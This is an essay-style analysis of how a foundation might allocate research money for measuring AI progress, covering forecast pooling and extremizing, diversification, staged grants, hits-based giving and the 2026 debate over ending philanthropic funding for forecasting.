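A funder who wants to triangulate will often do better by funding a new team than by funding a second method from the same team. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that when people estimate correlations, averaging across more experts generally improves accuracy much more than having one expert use more methods. But the new team needs its own data, or it may repeat the first team's errors. In the two-plan example, two 60% studies that were never both wrong would be worth 3.6 units, almost twice as much as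 an independent pair.

A reader can abuse triangulation by dismissing any unwelcome result as biased in whichever direction suits them. This is another reason to grade studies before seeing their results.

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Some people think several pieces of weak evidence are a better basis for decisions than a single impressive argument. Holden Karnofsky defended a version of this view in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has to compare very different causes. Sequence thinking means building one model, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of any that are very uncertain, however extreme their conclusions.

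Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonization. In his example of sequence thinking, the donor cuts her estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% to allow for various doubts. Together, the cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but it is still higher than the one for the vaccine charity because the original number was so large. A cluster thinker would treat that calculation as only one argument for the space charity. She would choose the vaccine charity because its estimate is more reliable, its organisation is better and expert opinion supports it.

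Karnofsky's main argument is that one missing or badly estimated number can ruin a long calculation. An example from AI forecasting is Cotra's timeline model, which assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. He still values sequence thinking for generating ideas and making assumptions visible to critics, but he prefers cluster thinking for choosing between a given set of actions. A foundation could follow this advice by treating its value-of-information calculation as one perspective, alongside the applicants' past work and the opinions of people who would use the results.

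The post notes an overlap with Jonah Sinick's contrast between many weak arguments and one relatively strong one. Suppose that six arguments support a claim and each has an even chance of being worthless. If they fail independently, the chance that all six are worthless is only 1.6%. But if there is also a 20% chance of a common fault that would defeat them all, that chance rises to at least 20%. For example, an investor might like a startup because its sector is growing, her colleagues are enthusiastic, talented people are joining and the product seems promising, but a bubble could explain all four.

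The main objection is that weak arguments are easy to collect for one side. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true can usually find several, and someone whose friends all believe it will hear many more. The effect on the evidence can be very large. Suppose an advocate presents five "fast" results from 60% studies and leaves out the rest:

| Studies the advocate could choose from | Likelihood ratio of being shown five "fast" results |
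|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.05 |

An advocate with 20 studies to choose from could find five "fast" results 95% of the time even if progress were slow. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend directly estimating how often equally convincing evidence would appear if the claim were false. A strong argument is harder to produce on demand than several weak results, so comparing the best argument on each side gives some protection against selective evidence.

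Defenders of weak arguments reply that people should look for them on both sides and ask opponents to supply some. A stricter version is to write down four to eight things that would probably be true if the claim were correct, and only then check them. This prevents people from choosing arguments after seeing the evidence, though they may still choose predictions they already expect to come true.

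Some lists of arguments are really chains of steps that must all hold. For example, AI speeds up research only if all four steps from a capable model to better AI hold, and evidence for one step cannot replace evidence for another. If each step has an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, all four have a 41% chance of holding together. A reader who counted four favourable findings as four independent arguments for the conclusion would be far too confident.

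One result with a ratio of 20 outweighs seven independent results with ratios of 1.5 each, and a strict limit on the influence of any one study would discard much of the evidence it provides. Such a limit makes most sense when the high ratio depends on a doubtful model.

### When to make pooled forecasts more extreme

A funder with several forecasts usually averages them. The average can be too cautious, so statisticians sometimes extremize it, which means pushing it further in the direction the evidence has already moved it.

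*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin of unknown bias to show when a pooled forecast should be more extreme than the individual forecasts. Two experts each start with a probability of 1/2 that the next flip will be heads, and raise it to 2/3 after seeing one flip come up heads. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 3/4, because there were two heads. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would give 4/5, which is slightly too high because both flips depend on the same unknown bias.

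Average forecasts are too close to 50% because partly informed people give moderate answers. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) models a forecaster with no information as saying 50%, and one with complete information as certain and correct. When people each hold a different piece of the evidence, their forecasts all stay fairly close to 50%, so the average does too.

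If the forecasters started from the same prior, a simple correction is

- pooled log-odds = prior log-odds + k × (average log-odds − prior log-odds)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and k is the effective number of independent forecasters. For five forecasters who have each moved from 30% to 39%, the result depends almost entirely on how much evidence they share:

| Correlation between their evidence | k | Pooled forecast |
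|---|---|---|
| 1 (all the same evidence) | 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 46% |
| 0 (all separate evidence) | 5 | 76% |

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) presents a more detailed model that contains the same expression, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), with the share of overlapping information in place of r. The model multiplies this expression by a term that depends on how much information the forecasters have. The model implies more extremizing for large, expert and diverse groups, and less for people who collaborate, share resources or face a hard problem. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) similarly concludes that the average forecast of a close team needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot.

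Some methods push every forecast away from 50%, which is a mistake if the forecasters started from a different prior. With k at 1.7, such a method would turn the five forecasts of 39% into 32%, even though every forecaster had found evidence that progress was fast. To avoid this, the foundation would need to know those priors, and few panels ask for them.

The case for extremizing AI timelines is usually weak, because the best-known forecasters have seen much the same public evidence and disagree mainly about how to interpret it. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of three experts, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, is a reasonable option. The mixture keeps their disagreement as uncertainty about the date, which extremizing would wrongly reduce. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later and Erdil has moved his earlier, so a reader who picked either forecast in 2023 would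 have had to move towards the other.

Extremizing makes more sense when panel members know different things, such as a panel with a chip supplier, a manager at an AI company and an economist with unpublished data on adoption. To check whether they do, a funder can ask each member to write down a forecast, a prior and the main evidence before any discussion. If members list nearly the same evidence, the funder should use the plain average and consider replacing some of them.

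## How to divide a budget among uncertain studies

A funder who knows which studies could go wrong together still has to decide how many to pay for. Suppose the foundation has $1.2 million for research on AI progress. It could make four grants of $300,000 or put everything into one large study. People give several reasons for the usual advice to diversify, and some of them hardly apply to research.

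### Reasons to spread the money

A funder who cares only about how much good its money does on average doesn't have an investor's reason to diversify, which is to avoid large losses. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 post *Hits-based Giving*, written for Open Philanthropy, compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and treats them as equally promising. Spreading $10 million over ten independent grants of the second kind would cut the chance of achieving nothing from 90% to 35%, but the average number of deaths prevented per dollar would stay the same. Programme staff may still want to reduce that chance, because a board that sees a run of failures might close the programme before it has a success.

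Diminishing returns are a better reason, if they exist. In the earlier price list, each percentage point of accuracy above 50% cost $30,000. Suppose the foundation has four separate decisions to make, each with the same payoffs and prior as the choice between the fast and slow plans:

| What $1.2 million buys | Total value |
|---|---|
| One 90% study, for one decision | 13.4 units |
| Two 70% studies, for two decisions | 8.4 units |
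| Four 60% studies, for four decisions | 0 |

Spreading the money across studies is a mistake when small gains in accuracy wouldn't change any decision. But spending more on one study has diminishing returns once most of its remaining error is bias. In METR's follow-up experiment, for example, more tasks would hardly have helped. At that stage, a funder should pay for a different method.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave another reason in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He argued that a scientific community can do better by dividing its members between rival theories or methods than by having everyone follow the most promising one. Suppose there are two ways to measure how much AI speeds up research, and only one of them can work. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that it is method A and a 40% chance that it is B. A team using the right method has a 30% chance of success.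 If ten teams all use method A, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. If six use A and four use B, it is 83%.

This reasoning doesn't apply to very small budgets. A funder who can afford two teams should have both use method A, since a second team using A adds slightly more (12.6 percentage points) than a first team using B (12.0). The third team should use B. Researchers choosing for themselves might all prefer the method with the better odds, so a funder can help by paying some of them to try the other one.

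A funder that tries several methods also learns which to use next. Suppose an established method produces studies worth 4 units each, while a new method has a 25% chance of producing studies worth 8 units and otherwise produces studies worth 1. The first study with the new method is worth 2.75 units on average, so a foundation making a single grant should stay with the established one. If it plans five grants, it can try the new method once and then use whichever is better, for an average total of 22.75 units instead of 20. The trial is worthwhile if the foundation plans at least three grants and can tell quickly whether the new method worked. METR learned within months that its developers were withholding tasks, but a funder comparing two ways of forecasting 2040 would learn much more slowly.

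The last reason is that independent errors partly cancel when studies are combined. Six grants that all extend one data series may be worth only about 1.2 independent studies, as in the earlier example. With the same correlation within each source, two grants for each of three unrelated data sources would be worth 3.3.

These arguments support funding studies that test different possibilities, use different methods and would fail for different reasons. They don't support making many grants for its own sake, because lower variance is worth little to this funder and splitting money too finely can make every study useless. One experiment and one survey are more diverse than four organisations that all extrapolate METR's time horizons. Before choosing, a funder can group proposals that share most of their data, methods and people, and treat each group as a single bet.

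### Six weak studies or one better one

Even fully independent studies may be a poor purchase if each is weak. The foundation with a 30% prior switches to the fast plan only if "fast" results from 60% studies outnumber "slow" ones by at least two. One "fast" result from a 70% study is enough to make it switch, and such a study is worth 4.2 units. The table shows how many 60% studies would match that value and how little they would have to cost. The last column assumes that the 70% study costs $300,000, which leaves a net gain of 1.2 units.

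| Independent 60% studies | Value | Highest price per study to break even | Highest price per study to beat the 70% study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 2 | 2.0 units | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | 2.1 units | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | 3.5 units | $88,000 | $58,000 |
| 5 | 3.6 units | $73,000 | $49,000 |
| 6 | 4.8 units | $80,000 | $60,000 |

The third and fifth studies add almost nothing. With three studies, for example, the foundation would switch only if all three came out "fast".

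It takes six 60% studies to beat one 70% study. The six are the better purchase only if each costs less than about $60,000, a fifth of the 70% study's price. If they cost more, the foundation should buy the 70% study, provided it costs less than $420,000. If the 70% study costs more than that, two 60% studies are worth buying at up to $100,000 each. If both kinds are too expensive, the foundation should keep its money and follow the slow plan.

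Weak studies are less valuable when they share errors. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.2, six weak studies are worth about as much as three independent ones, which is roughly half as much as the 70% study.

But the comparison also assumes that the foundation knows how accurate each study is. Suppose each study independently has a one-in-five chance of being no better than a coin toss, and the foundation can't tell which ones are. The value of the 70% study falls from 4.2 units to 2.4, while the value of six 60% studies falls from 4.8 to 3.2. Uncertainty about quality is therefore a stronger argument for using several teams than variance is. It applies best to new methods, where reviewers have little idea how often studies go wrong.

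### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, because a few large successes may outweigh the failures. Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. His examples of hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He admitted that these cases could reflect survivorship bias, since nobody had counted the failures behind each success. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, later proposed a study to count how many successes the approach produces.

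The argument holds only if payoffs are very large compared with the cost. If one study in ten succeeds and each costs 3 units, every success has to be worth at least 30 units. No measurement can be worth that much for the foundation's own decision, because even perfect information is worth only 18 units to it. A project with a 10% chance of settling the question completely is therefore worth only 1.8 units, or $180,000.

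A published measurement may be useful to many people, some of whom make much larger decisions than this foundation does. If ten other organisations faced the same choice, settling the question would be 11 times as valuable. New methods and datasets are more likely than another estimate to be major successes, because other researchers can keep using them. METR's time horizon is a plausible example, though nobody has shown how many decisions it improved. Karnofsky recommends considering both the best plausible case and the worst, which for a measurement is that many people believe a wrong figure.

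Surveying people before and after a measurement can show whether it changes their views. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveying 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices without AI to succeed at three core tasks, but 7% did, and AI helped less than most respondents had expected. The researchers then repeated the survey, which also asked about the overall level of biological risk. A funder could require a similar pair of surveys for any large study of AI R&D automation. They would show whether the study had surprised the people it was meant to inform, but not whether those people made better decisions.

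Some of Karnofsky's principles suit measurement badly. He accepted a risk of intellectual bubbles, because ruling out advice from friends with similar values might mean missing the best projects. That may be reasonable for funding a campaign or an invention, but in a portfolio of evidence, studies chosen this way would share errors. He also didn't require strong evidence before funding a project, but that is a rule for choosing projects and doesn't justify believing their weak results.

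### Staged grants

A funder can lose less if a study fails by paying for a cheap pilot first, deciding in advance what result counts as a pass, and expanding the grant only if the pilot passes. Suppose a new design has an even chance of working, and the full study costs 3 units. If the design works, it will produce a 70% study, worth 4.2 units. If it fails, the result will be useless, and the funder will know to ignore it.

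- full grant at once: 0.5 × 4.2 − 3 = −0.9 units
- pilot for $30,000, then the full grant if it passes: −0.3 + 0.5 × (4.2 − 3) = 0.3 units

The pilot turns an average loss of $90,000 into an average gain of $30,000, assuming it always correctly shows whether a design works. If one in five of the designs that don't work passed the pilot, the gain would disappear.

The test for a second payment should be whether the design works, because a pilot is too small to answer the main question. For an experiment like METR's, a funder could ask how many developers accept random assignment and how many tasks they withhold. If about 40% of the developers in METR's follow-up withheld tasks, a pilot with ten of them would have had a 99% chance of including at least one who did. Paying all ten $50 an hour for ten two-hour tasks each would have cost $10,000. This pilot could reveal the problem but couldn't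 measure the speedup with any precision. Making the second payment depend on a striking early result would also encourage researchers to find one.

The foundation can also treat whole studies as stages. Suppose it buys 60% studies one at a time, gives up as soon as "slow" results are ahead by one, and switches plans once "fast" results are ahead by three. On average it will buy 2.8 studies and gain 4.0 units. This beats the $300,000 study if each 60% study costs less than about $102,000, or about a third of that study's price instead of a fifth. The saving comes mainly from stopping early, since the foundation buys no more studies if the first result is "slow".

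The main drawback of staging is delay. Under this rule, the foundation can't switch until it finishes a third study, so if each study takes six months, it will wait at least a year and a half. In the earlier example, losing one fifth of the fast plan's payoff was enough to make the 70% study worthless. Staging is therefore best for pilots that take weeks, and for questions that will still matter after several rounds.

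### Evidence from science funding

Frequent tests could also make researchers too cautious. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, appoints scientists for about five years at a time, lets them change direction, and keeps paying them for two years if it ends the appointment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically pays for a defined project for three to five years and is less forgiving of failure when deciding whether to renew.

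The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly needed NIH money to continue their work. HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so the researchers gave more weight to prizewinners with similar records and compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, which suggests that they took more risks.

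HHMI's reviews became stricter over time, ending 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the rest after the second. A scientist's output had no clear effect on the first decision but did affect the second. This fits Manso's theory that the best way to encourage new ideas is to tolerate early failure, reward success later and give good feedback along the way.

These results are less conclusive than they look. HHMI may have been good at choosing people who were already about to do unusual work. Its scientists also had more money, and published no more papers per dollar than those funded by the NIH. The blog Nintil says the effect may be too large to be true and doubts that the model can expand beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that it could grow easily, partly because its detailed reviews take so much of leading scientists' time.

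For AI measurement, the freedom to change direction seems the most useful part. METR's experiment became unreliable as developers became reluctant to work without AI, and a grant tied to the original plan would have paid for more flawed data. The long wait is a bigger problem, because HHMI scientists began to pull ahead only four to five years after appointment, which is too long for a foundation that must choose a plan before the end of 2028. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a measurement is accurate. A sensible compromise is to be strict about whether a pilot's design works but lenient about its findings, so that researchers don't lose money for reporting a null result.

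Longer grants might not make AI researchers bolder. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that, on average, grant length had no significant effect on researchers' willingness to take risks, and that longer grants increased it only among tenured professors. Most staff at small AI research nonprofits don't have that job security. The study also found that researchers with larger and longer grants put less emphasis on speed, which is a drawback when AI tools change every few months.

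Reviewers can also discourage risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk in four ways, such as how far researchers had moved from their earlier work. By every measure, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the gap was larger for new investigators. An earlier Brookings paper on this research (2023) did not settle whether first applications face the same penalty, and proposed randomised trials of changes to the review process. In *Peer review*, a study of mock evaluations, a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

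Averaging the scores can add to the problem. *Choose Your Moments* notes that agencies typically rank proposals by their average score, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks. Suppose each extra point doubles the expected impact, and three reviewers give one proposal 10, 4 and 4, and another 7, 7 and 7. The second has the higher average score, but the first has almost three times the average expected impact, because a 10 represents 64 times as much impact as a 4.

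In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, Franzoni and Stephan (2021) look for ways to review risky proposals without penalising them. They distinguish projects with a high risk of failure from projects that reviewers can't assess with any confidence. An uplift experiment with a known recruitment problem is the first kind, and a completely new way to measure AI's research judgment is probably the second. A pilot is more useful for the new method, because it gives reviewers a basis for estimating the chance of success.

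Nobody knows whether funders of AI measurement have the same bias against risk as NIH reviewers. Much of the money comes from a few foundations whose staff choose grants themselves. The largest has openly defended taking risks, so it could easily err by taking too much risk.

### Forecasting what a proposal is worth

In autumn 2023, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, and Metaculus asked reviewers in a pilot to forecast a proposal's results instead of giving it a general score (Wu 2024, *Predicting Progress*). FAS recruited 20 experts to each review one of five life sciences proposals, and received 19 complete reviews. Each proposal had two milestones. Reviewers estimated the probability that researchers would reach each milestone by the end of 2030 with $50 million in funding, and rated the milestone's scientific and social impact on a scale of 1 to 10, where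 each extra point meant twice as much impact.

Wu and Dworkin, in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, explain how to combine these answers. If the second milestone builds on the first, the calculation is

- expected value = v₁ × P₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × P₂

where v is a milestone's value and P the probability of reaching it. For one proposal, reviewers gave the first milestone an 88% chance and an average scientific score of 6.41, and the second a 36% chance and a score of 8.21. Converting the scores into impact, by raising 2 to the power of each, gives values of 85 and 296. The expected value is then about 75 + 76 = 151, and half of it comes from the milestone that will probably fail. If a funder put the raw scores into the formula instead, that milestone would contribute only about a tenth of the total, and the method would favour safe projects again.

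The method's formula for goals that don't depend on each other also needs correcting before funders copy it. Wu and Dworkin subtract a term for the chance of reaching both goals, but that term cancels out in their own derivation, which leaves v₁P₁ + v₂P₂. For two equally valuable goals with chances of 55% and 40%, the correct total is 0.95 times the value of one goal, while the published formula gives 0.51.

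Most reviewers liked the approach, but many found the forecasts difficult. The proposals were only a page or two long, so reviewers couldn't judge the methods properly. Some milestones were so loosely worded that researchers could have met them without achieving anything important. Reviewers weren't sure what counted as social impact. They also needed a common reference point for the scale, so FAS told them how a separate group of scientists had rated an average NIH grant. The pilot had no control group and no real money to award, and panels won't judge the impact until 2032. It therefore showed that reviewers can make such forecasts, but not that the forecasts lead to better grants.

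The probability questions would work well for AI measurement, where milestones can be precise and due within a year. A funder could ask how likely a team is to recruit 50 developers and finish with an interval narrower than 20 points. Impact is harder to score, because a measurement has no value until someone uses it. Reviewers would have to say which results would change a particular decision and how likely those results are. The FAS pilot also left out the value of null results to keep the reviewers' task simple. This would be a serious omission for AI measurement, because finding that AI saves no time may matter as much as finding that it saves a lot.

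Wu and Dworkin also recommend asking how likely a result is without the grant. FAS assumed that its projects would not happen otherwise, but an AI company may already be collecting the data a proposed study would collect. If reviewers think there is a 60% chance that the company will publish the same figures, a study worth 4.2 units adds only about 1.7 and no longer justifies a $300,000 grant.

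## When to stop: the dispute over forecasting grants

Funders make a similar calculation when a grantee asks for more money, but by then they can look at what the earlier grants achieved. In 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund, and a former top forecaster publicly argued that philanthropists should stop paying for forecasting. His critics and supporters disagreed mostly about what would count as evidence that a forecast had helped.

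### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving had planned to give $8–10 million through its last open call, on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed to applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects from the call than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

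Coefficient Giving did not explain the decision in either notice. Sempere wrote in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that he felt freer to discuss the programme because he was losing a grant connected with his newsletter. If other grantees had also held back criticism while they were funded, the lack of complaints before the closure was weak evidence that the fund was doing well.

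The fund's closure reduced the money for forecasting but did not end it. A commenter put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, and the critic who started the dispute expected Coefficient Giving to give forecasting at least $5 million in 2026 or 2027. Measurement has fared better, with Epoch AI receiving its largest payment from Coefficient Giving about six months after the fund closed.

The fund had already asked applicants for much of what its critics wanted. In its last call for applications, Coefficient Giving looked for forecasts that would guide action, and noted that most people wouldn't know what to do differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45% to 60%. It also favoured applicants who could show that decision-makers wanted their work.

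### The argument for stopping

The critic was Marcus Abramovitch, who for about a year was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold. Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, points out that he would gain status if people found forecasting useful, which makes his criticism more credible. He has other interests too, since Abramovitch spends much of his free time on animal welfare, a cause he considers more successful. His argument has four steps:

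1. Donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting.
2. After spending that much, they should be able to point to decisions that forecasts clearly improved, and he sees hardly any.
3. Hits-based giving may have justified the first grants, but it also requires funders to end bets that do not pay off.
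4. Forecasting should therefore no longer be a major target for philanthropic money.

He thinks the grants continued because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture. He also compares forecasters to blockchain promoters, who start with a tool and then look for a problem it might solve.

The $100 million is Abramovitch's rough estimate from Coefficient Giving's grant records. He had listed the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, as receiving millions, but accepted a correction from someone at the centre, who said that it had not and that it earned most of its income from clients. Another commenter estimated that forecasting gets about $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future, and thought that even this figure would have to include METR and *AI 2027*.

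A smaller total would not weaken the argument much, since a funder could expect some results from $50 million too. But money already spent is not in itself a reason to stop. If the next $10 million would do $20 million worth of good, a funder should spend it even if all the earlier money was wasted. Past grants matter as evidence of what the next one will achieve.

The strength of that evidence depends on whether successes would become public. Suppose a funder initially sees a 50% chance that forecasting works as a cause. If it works, each $10 million grant has a 20% chance of producing a clear success, and if it doesn't, none will. Ten grants without a known success would lower the funder's estimate from 50% to about 10% if every success became public, to 26% if half did, and to 40% if one in five did.

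One possible success is Open Philanthropy's research on cultivated meat, which found that the meat would be hard to make cheaply. One commenter credited the research with improving the use of millions of dollars for animal welfare, but another doubted whether it had moved opinion in the right direction. Abramovitch contrasts such cases with the hundreds of millions of hens now living outside cages and the roughly 200,000 lives he credits a malaria charity with saving. Those results are hard for any kind of research to match, because researchers depend on someone else to act.

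Abramovitch also argues that if forecasts were valuable, more people would pay for them directly. He estimates that people trade about $500 billion a year on prediction markets, where they bet on future events, but he considers most of the questions, such as how a basketball player will perform, useless. This is reasonable evidence that few private buyers want policy forecasts, but weaker evidence about the value of those forecasts to the public, because a government agency may benefit from a forecast it has no authority to buy, and nobody can charge everyone who reads a published one.

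### The Forecasting Research Institute's reply

The institute's chief executive answered in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, after declaring his conflict of interest. He wrote that the institute had influenced AI companies' policies for handling more capable models, advised senior American national security officials and informed research at British and American agencies. He said he could not publish most of the details.

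The chief executive's most detailed example concerns Coefficient Giving itself. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that people who disagreed about AI's effects were not really arguing about progress on those benchmarks. He says this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and the funder cited the tournament in its announcement. Much of the tournament's value in this case came from showing which measurements would not settle the disagreement, and an accuracy score would not capture that value.

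He thinks funders should compare his institute with think tanks and with groups that publish data for everyone, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI. The benefits of such work are spread over many readers and hard to measure. He admits that most attempts to evaluate it have disappointed him, and says he would like the institute to do better.

He also concedes to the critics that forecasting has had far less impact than he once hoped, that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that many forecasts lack the detailed research that would let a decision-maker examine the reasoning. He is unsure whether the work will have enough impact in future, but is optimistic, partly because AI may make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Sceptics answer that nearly every field can claim AI will transform it. Cheaper forecasts are also a reason to spend less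 on human panels, unless the panels do something AI cannot, such as persuade officials who trust named experts.

A commenter replied that companies' safety policies are poor and that the institute may have made them worse. He was thinking of the tournament's superforecasters, who he believed had set the chance that AI will cause human extinction absurdly low. The chief executive answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have broadly agreed so far. That makes the objection less relevant but does not show that the advice was right, since both groups could be wrong.

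Other critics said that if the institute's case rests on AI, its grants should have to compete with everything else in the AI safety budget. The chief executive agreed and promised a fuller account of the institute's impact. As of late October 2026, his reply still described that account as forthcoming.

### Accurate forecasts that nobody uses

Several people who work in forecasting agree with Abramovitch that much of the money went to the wrong things. The commenter from the Swift Centre thinks funders spent too much on platforms and research and too little on helping institutions use forecasts. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by someone who later worked at the Swift Centre, describes interest from the Bank of England and from the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials. Its author could not find a funder to pay for the workshops these institutions wanted, or for six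 months of work to get through their purchasing process. People who sell such training have an obvious motive to say it deserves more money, but a funder can test the claim cheaply by asking the institutions.

*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* lists reasons why forecasts are not used in decisions. Powerful people may not want a record of how often they are wrong. A good average score does little to reassure someone making a single important decision. Forecasters usually estimate whether something will happen, whereas a manager wants to know what to do. Suppliers of forecasting software say that clients leave because staff stop taking part or leaders ignore the results, and hardly ever because the forecasts were inaccurate.

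If this is right, a grant for a more accurate forecasting method will often fail even if the method works. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, divides forecasting grants into four groups:

- better methods
- platforms and other ways of popularising forecasting
- forecasting teams inside influential institutions
- public forecasts that many people can use

He doubts that more precision is worth funding, since he knows of no important institution that would act differently if a forecast were 65% rather than 63%. He investigated a grant to set up forecasting at a think tank, and the people he interviewed mostly valued the process, which made staff ask clearer questions and state their disagreements openly. That may well be useful, but a funder paying for better discussions should compare the grant with other ways to get them.

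Some uses of forecasts are easy to trace. The economist Eva Vivalt, who is involved with a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, uses them to decide how many people an experiment needs. If researchers expect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and forecasters expect 0.2, detecting the smaller effect takes (0.3/0.2)² = 2.25 times as many participants. Vivalt reports that averaging several people's forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and that further adjustments removed about 60% of the remaining error. She thinks researchers have only begun to use forecasts this way. METR's planned uplift experiments could be a good place to try it.

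### A test in dollars

A funder can estimate the most it should pay for a forecast by multiplying three numbers:

- value of a forecast = money it could guide × share it does guide × improvement in how well that money is spent

Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year, and a forecast guides $10 million of that and makes it do 2% more good. The forecast is then worth $200,000, so the foundation should not pay $300,000 for it. The 2% could come from a 10% chance that the forecast changes a decision and a 20% better outcome if it does.

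| Money a forecast could guide | Share it does guide | Improvement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 2% | $0.2 million |
| $100 million | 10% | 40% | $4 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | 2% | $0.2 million |
| $1 billion | 10% | 2% | $2 million |
| $8 billion | 10% | 2% | $16 million |

The $4 million is the earlier estimate for timelines research, which assumed that a forecast completely reverses a funder's view. Few forecasts do that, and 2% is a more cautious guess for an ordinary forecast.

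The last row is close to what the Forecasting Fund reportedly gave in 2025. At these rates, its grants would have had to guide a tenth of $8 billion in spending to be worth their cost. Coefficient Giving's own grants came to just over $1 billion that year, so the fund could hardly have been worth its cost without improving decisions outside Coefficient Giving. The institute's chief executive argues similarly that governments and philanthropists are spending many billions on AI policy, and that spending a very small fraction of this on better forecasts seems reasonable. But a forecast's value also depends on how much of the spending it actually guides. A forecast that guides 1% of $1 billion is worth no more than one that guides 10% of $100 million.

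Cheap work can be worth its cost even if it has very little influence. In the LessWrong discussion of Abramovitch's post, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an organiser of the annual AI forecasting surveys said he had spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey, and guessed that his helpers had spent 20 to 60 hours in total. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that work would have cost less than $8,000. The survey would be worth that if it made $400,000 of spending 2% more effective. He was not sure how much impact the surveys had, and called the decision to run another one borderline.

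The formula is less suitable when the decision is not about money. A law on AI safety may cost the government little and still matter a great deal. The funder would then have to estimate how much it would pay for a better law and multiply that by the chance that the forecast leads to one. If a forecast remains useful for several years, the funder should also count the spending it guides in each year.

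### Tracing a forecast's influence

The hardest number to estimate is the improvement, because it depends on what people would have done without the forecast. Suppose the benchmarks call gave out $20 million, and this money did 20% more good than it would have done elsewhere. If there was a 10% chance that Coefficient Giving would not have made the call without the tournament, the tournament's contribution was worth 0.1 × 0.2 × $20 million = $0.4 million. At a 50% chance, it would have been worth $2 million. These figures are invented, but a funder could ask the staff who planned such a call for their own estimates.

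The benefits of several studies, estimated one at a time, may not add up to their combined benefit. If two reports each contained enough evidence to persuade an official, she would have made the same decision with only one of them. Evaluated separately, neither report would appear to have had any effect, even though she would have decided differently if she had seen neither. A funder that supported both should evaluate them together.

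Memory is also unreliable, so it is better to record the decision in advance. The foundation in the two-plan example could write down which plan it would choose, and how confident it is, before it reads the forecast. A funder that makes many similar decisions could give forecasts to a random half of its grantmakers and compare their choices with those of the rest. Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in her field.

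A funder can still check a grantee's claims when secrecy makes public proof difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute already shows its confidential cases to its funders. For a more independent check, a funder could pay an outsider, bound by a confidentiality agreement, to interview the people who received the advice. An official who cannot discuss a decision in public may be able to tell the reviewer whether the forecast changed it. If that is impossible, the funder should give the claim some credit, but less than one it can check, because grantees naturally remember their successes.

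Citations are easy to count, but they don't show whether a forecast changed a decision. The institute has targets for how often prominent publications cite its work, and its chief executive points to citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, Stanford's AI Index and several newspapers. These are evidence that people read the forecasts, which they have to do before they can use them. But the foundation could cite a 60% study in its annual report and still follow the slow plan as before. Writers may also cite a forecast because it supports what they already believed, or to criticise it.

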